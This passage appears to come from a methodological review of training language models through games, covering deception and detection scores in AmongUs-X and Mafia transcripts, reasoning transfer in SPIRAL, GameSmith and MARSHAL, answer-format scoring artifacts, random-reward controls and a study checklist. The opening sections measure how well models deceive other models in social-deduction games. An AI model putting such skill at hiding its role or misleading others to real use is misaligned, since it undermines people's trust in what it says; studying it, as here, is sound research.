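If the aim is to teach a skill such as spotting liars, the trainer should measure that skill directly. Mirakhor's AmongUs-X measures detection and deception in Among Us, using 8,718 games and 21 models from seven families. Before and after each discussion, every surviving player states the probability that each other player is an imposter. A crewmate's detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of these probabilities. An imposter's deception score is the drop in the crewmates' average suspicion of that imposter during the discussion, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 gives a score of −0.1.

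Mirakhor then rated 20 of the models by their wins in 6,798 games against each other. The crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with detection, but the imposter ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deception and 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. Two more sophisticated rating systems did no better on deception.

Mirakhor's result is a good reason not to treat imposter wins as a measure of lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* likewise found, over 1,100 games, that deception rarely improved win rates. But Mirakhor's conclusion that ratings based on wins miss deception entirely is a little too strong. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60. There was also little successful deception to detect. In games between copies, all 21 models left the crewmates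 more suspicious on average than before the discussion. An imposter whom nobody suspects at the start can't earn a good score either, because suspicion can only rise.

A skill score needs a comparison with guessing. In Mirakhor's games with two imposters, the models detected imposters no better than guessing, although Mirakhor describes detection as solved. With six players, a crewmate who gives each of the five others a 40% chance of being an imposter scores 0.76, and the models averaged 0.749. With seven players, guessing scores 0.778 and the models averaged 0.776. In games with one imposter, the models beat guessing by about 0.04 to 0.06.

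Human games provide another comparison. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) has a language model read transcripts of Mafia games and name the two mafia members. If the reading model identifies them less often in games between models than in games between people, the models playing are probably hiding their roles better than people do, at least from that reader.

### Whether games improve general reasoning

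Some researchers train on games mainly to improve a model's reasoning on other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested for this improvement in SPIRAL with six mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. The table compares self-play with copying the games of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, for all five models they trained.

| Model | Before | After copying games | After self-play |
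|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play. The other two had already had further training and gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the large gain may therefore come from habits a base model would learn through almost any further training, such as working through a problem and stating a clear answer. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest model to 43.4, so it is also hard to attribute the gain to the range of skills in the three games.

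Liu and colleagues argue that habits of reasoning carry over from games to mathematics. In samples from late in training, GPT-4.1 detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions, but expected-value calculations in 78% of the game records and only 28% of the solutions. These figures are compatible with habits carrying over, but training may just have made the trained model write out more of its reasoning everywhere.

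GameSmith helps separate the effect of the games from the effect of the teacher. Li and colleagues had small models copy Qwen3-32B's play, and had other copies of the same models learn from Qwen3-32B's solutions to ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The two datasets had the same number of tokens. The models that had copied the play then trained by self-play. The table gives averages over 13 reasoning tests.

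| Model | Before | Teacher's ordinary solutions | Teacher's games | Games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The smallest model gained 19.4 points in total. It could have gained 15.3 of those from the same teacher with ordinary problems instead of games. Using games added 1.7 points, and self-play added another 2.4. For Mistral, using games lowered the score by 5.8 points, and self-play recovered only 0.9.

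The smallest model scored 45.7 on mathematics after copying games and 40.6 after copying ordinary solutions, even though the ordinary data had two advantages. Its problems came with answer keys, so Li and colleagues could discard the teacher's wrong solutions, and 43% of it was competition mathematics. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that models learn something useful from the games themselves.

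The self-play scores are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues selected one of several versions saved during each run, whereas they used the final weights for the copying runs. For the smallest model, every version tested during self-play scored above the starting point, so its gain is probably real. GLM's gain of 0.3 could easily be due to the selection.

MARSHAL started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length. Training on three games raised the model's average score over seven tests from 60.7 to 62.8, while the SPIRAL-trained model reached 63.8. Most of MARSHAL's gain came from one multiple-choice mathematics test, AQuA-RAT, where its score rose from 39.8 to 52.0.

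Yuan and colleagues were more interested in groups of agents. They tested the model in a system where agents debate an answer and in AutoGen, where agents work on it together. The average score rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in the debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 in AutoGen. The largest gain on a single test in either system, ten points on the AIME mathematics competition, is three questions out of 30. A 7.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is 15 questions. The average gains are therefore better evidence than these headline figures, though they are also modest.

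On AQuA-RAT, the untrained model scored 39.8 alone but 80.7 in the debate system. Debate could raise the score, but a doubling suggests that the single-model test failed to count many correct answers.

### When the scorer misses the answer

A program usually looks for the model's answer in a particular place, often inside a LaTeX box. If training teaches the model to put its answer there, the score rises even if the answers stay the same.

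*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested how much of a reported gain depends on the scoring program. It scored the same stored outputs twice, once with commonly used programs and once with a program that also accepts an answer stated in the text. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, trained on mathematics rather than games, 82% of the reported gain on general multiple-choice tests disappeared under the second program. The figure was 77% when separate language models read the outputs. For one 32-billion-parameter pair it was about 2%, so a trainer has to check each case.

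GameSmith could have this problem, because its models learn to put their moves in a box and its tests count only boxed answers. Part of the 15.3-point gain available without games may therefore come from learning the answer format. The later gains of 1.7 and 2.4 points are less likely to come from this, since both models in each comparison had already learned to use the box.

Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the answer format by training a model on the boxed moves with the reasoning removed. The smallest model's score fell to 28.8 because it now answered immediately. This shows that the reasoning matters, but not how many of the untrained model's correct answers the scorer missed. Scoring the stored outputs again would give that number.

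In SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 10.5 points on the mathematics tests and 10.4 on the multiple-choice ones. Models in Lyu's experiments already boxed nearly all their free-form mathematics answers before training, so format probably doesn't explain most of the mathematics gain. Octothinker gained only 5.7 points on mathematics but 15.1 on multiple choice, so format may explain more of its improvement.

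### Training on random winners

Some models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The training method may reinforce what the model already does often, whatever the reward. The model may also have seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third view is that strong models can improve this way without either effect. Prompts also affect the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing the prompt format can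 substantially shift the untrained Qwen-Math model's score, which is the baseline for measuring the gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect of random rewards on an OLMo-2 model depended sharply on whether its random-token prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

A simple control for games is to repeat the whole training run but pick each winner by coin toss. If this version improves almost as much on the reasoning tests, learning to win wasn't the cause of the improvement. The main comparisons in SPIRAL, GameSmith and MARSHAL don't include this control.

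Liu and colleagues' training collapsed when the model played against a random opponent, which they take as evidence that random rewards weren't enough. But the model's own moves still affected who won, so the rewards weren't purely random. The gain in Octothinker, which isn't a Qwen model, is better evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen models.

### Equal budgets and repeated runs

A fair comparison gives each method the same resources. Li and colleagues matched the tokens in their copying experiments, but then added self-play training. Each self-play run used about 34 times as much computing as a copying run, not counting the computing used to produce the teacher's games. They did not test reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with the same extra computing, which would show whether the last 2.4 points needed games.

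Repeated training runs matter because results vary by chance from run to run, and playing more test games doesn't average out that variation. GameSmith's compute records list 16 copying runs for 16 results and 12 self-play runs for 12 results, so each result comes from a single run. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much results vary, because they ran self-play again with one game per variant instead of five. Scores changed by at most 0.3 points with CRAB, but one changed by 1.8 points with SPIRAL's running averages. A gap of 1.7 points between two single runs is therefore suggestive at best.

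GameSmith also partly replicates SPIRAL. Li and colleagues first trained four models to copy the teacher's play of SPIRAL's three games, then trained them with SPIRAL's self-play method. Self-play added 1.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points, far less than the 8 to 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for base models. The most likely reason is that copying the teacher had already given the models most of what a base model gains from self-play. The models may also have had little left to learn from the games, since the share of draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% during training. On Mistral, copying the teacher's play of SPIRAL's games lowered the average score slightly, from 43.1 to 42.7, and cut the GPQA-Diamond score from 32.2 to 16.9.

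The playbook experiment had a similar setback. When the researchers repeated it with Qwen3-32B, most of the gains disappeared, except in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That experiment didn't change the model's weights, but it still shows why it's useful to test a method on more than one model.

### A checklist for reading a study

1. Did the agent face a strong opponent that was absent from training, and play every seat equally often?
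2. Is the gain larger than 1/√n for a single win rate, or 1.4/√n for a difference between two versions?
3. Did the researchers choose the version, the opponent or the test after seeing the results? If so, did they test again with new games?
4. If the agent is meant for people, did enough different people play it, and how did another person do in the same seat?
5. Does the agent still play well when a rule changes, and how many of its old losses were just illegal moves?
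6. Did the researchers measure the skill they wanted to teach, and compare it with guessing?
7. For a gain in reasoning, what did the same teacher achieve without games, and what did an ordinary instruction-tuned model score?
8. Does the gain survive a scorer that accepts correct answers wherever the model states them?
9. Does the gain disappear when a coin toss decides who won?
10. Did each method get the same computing budget, and does the result hold over at least three training runs and more than one family of models?
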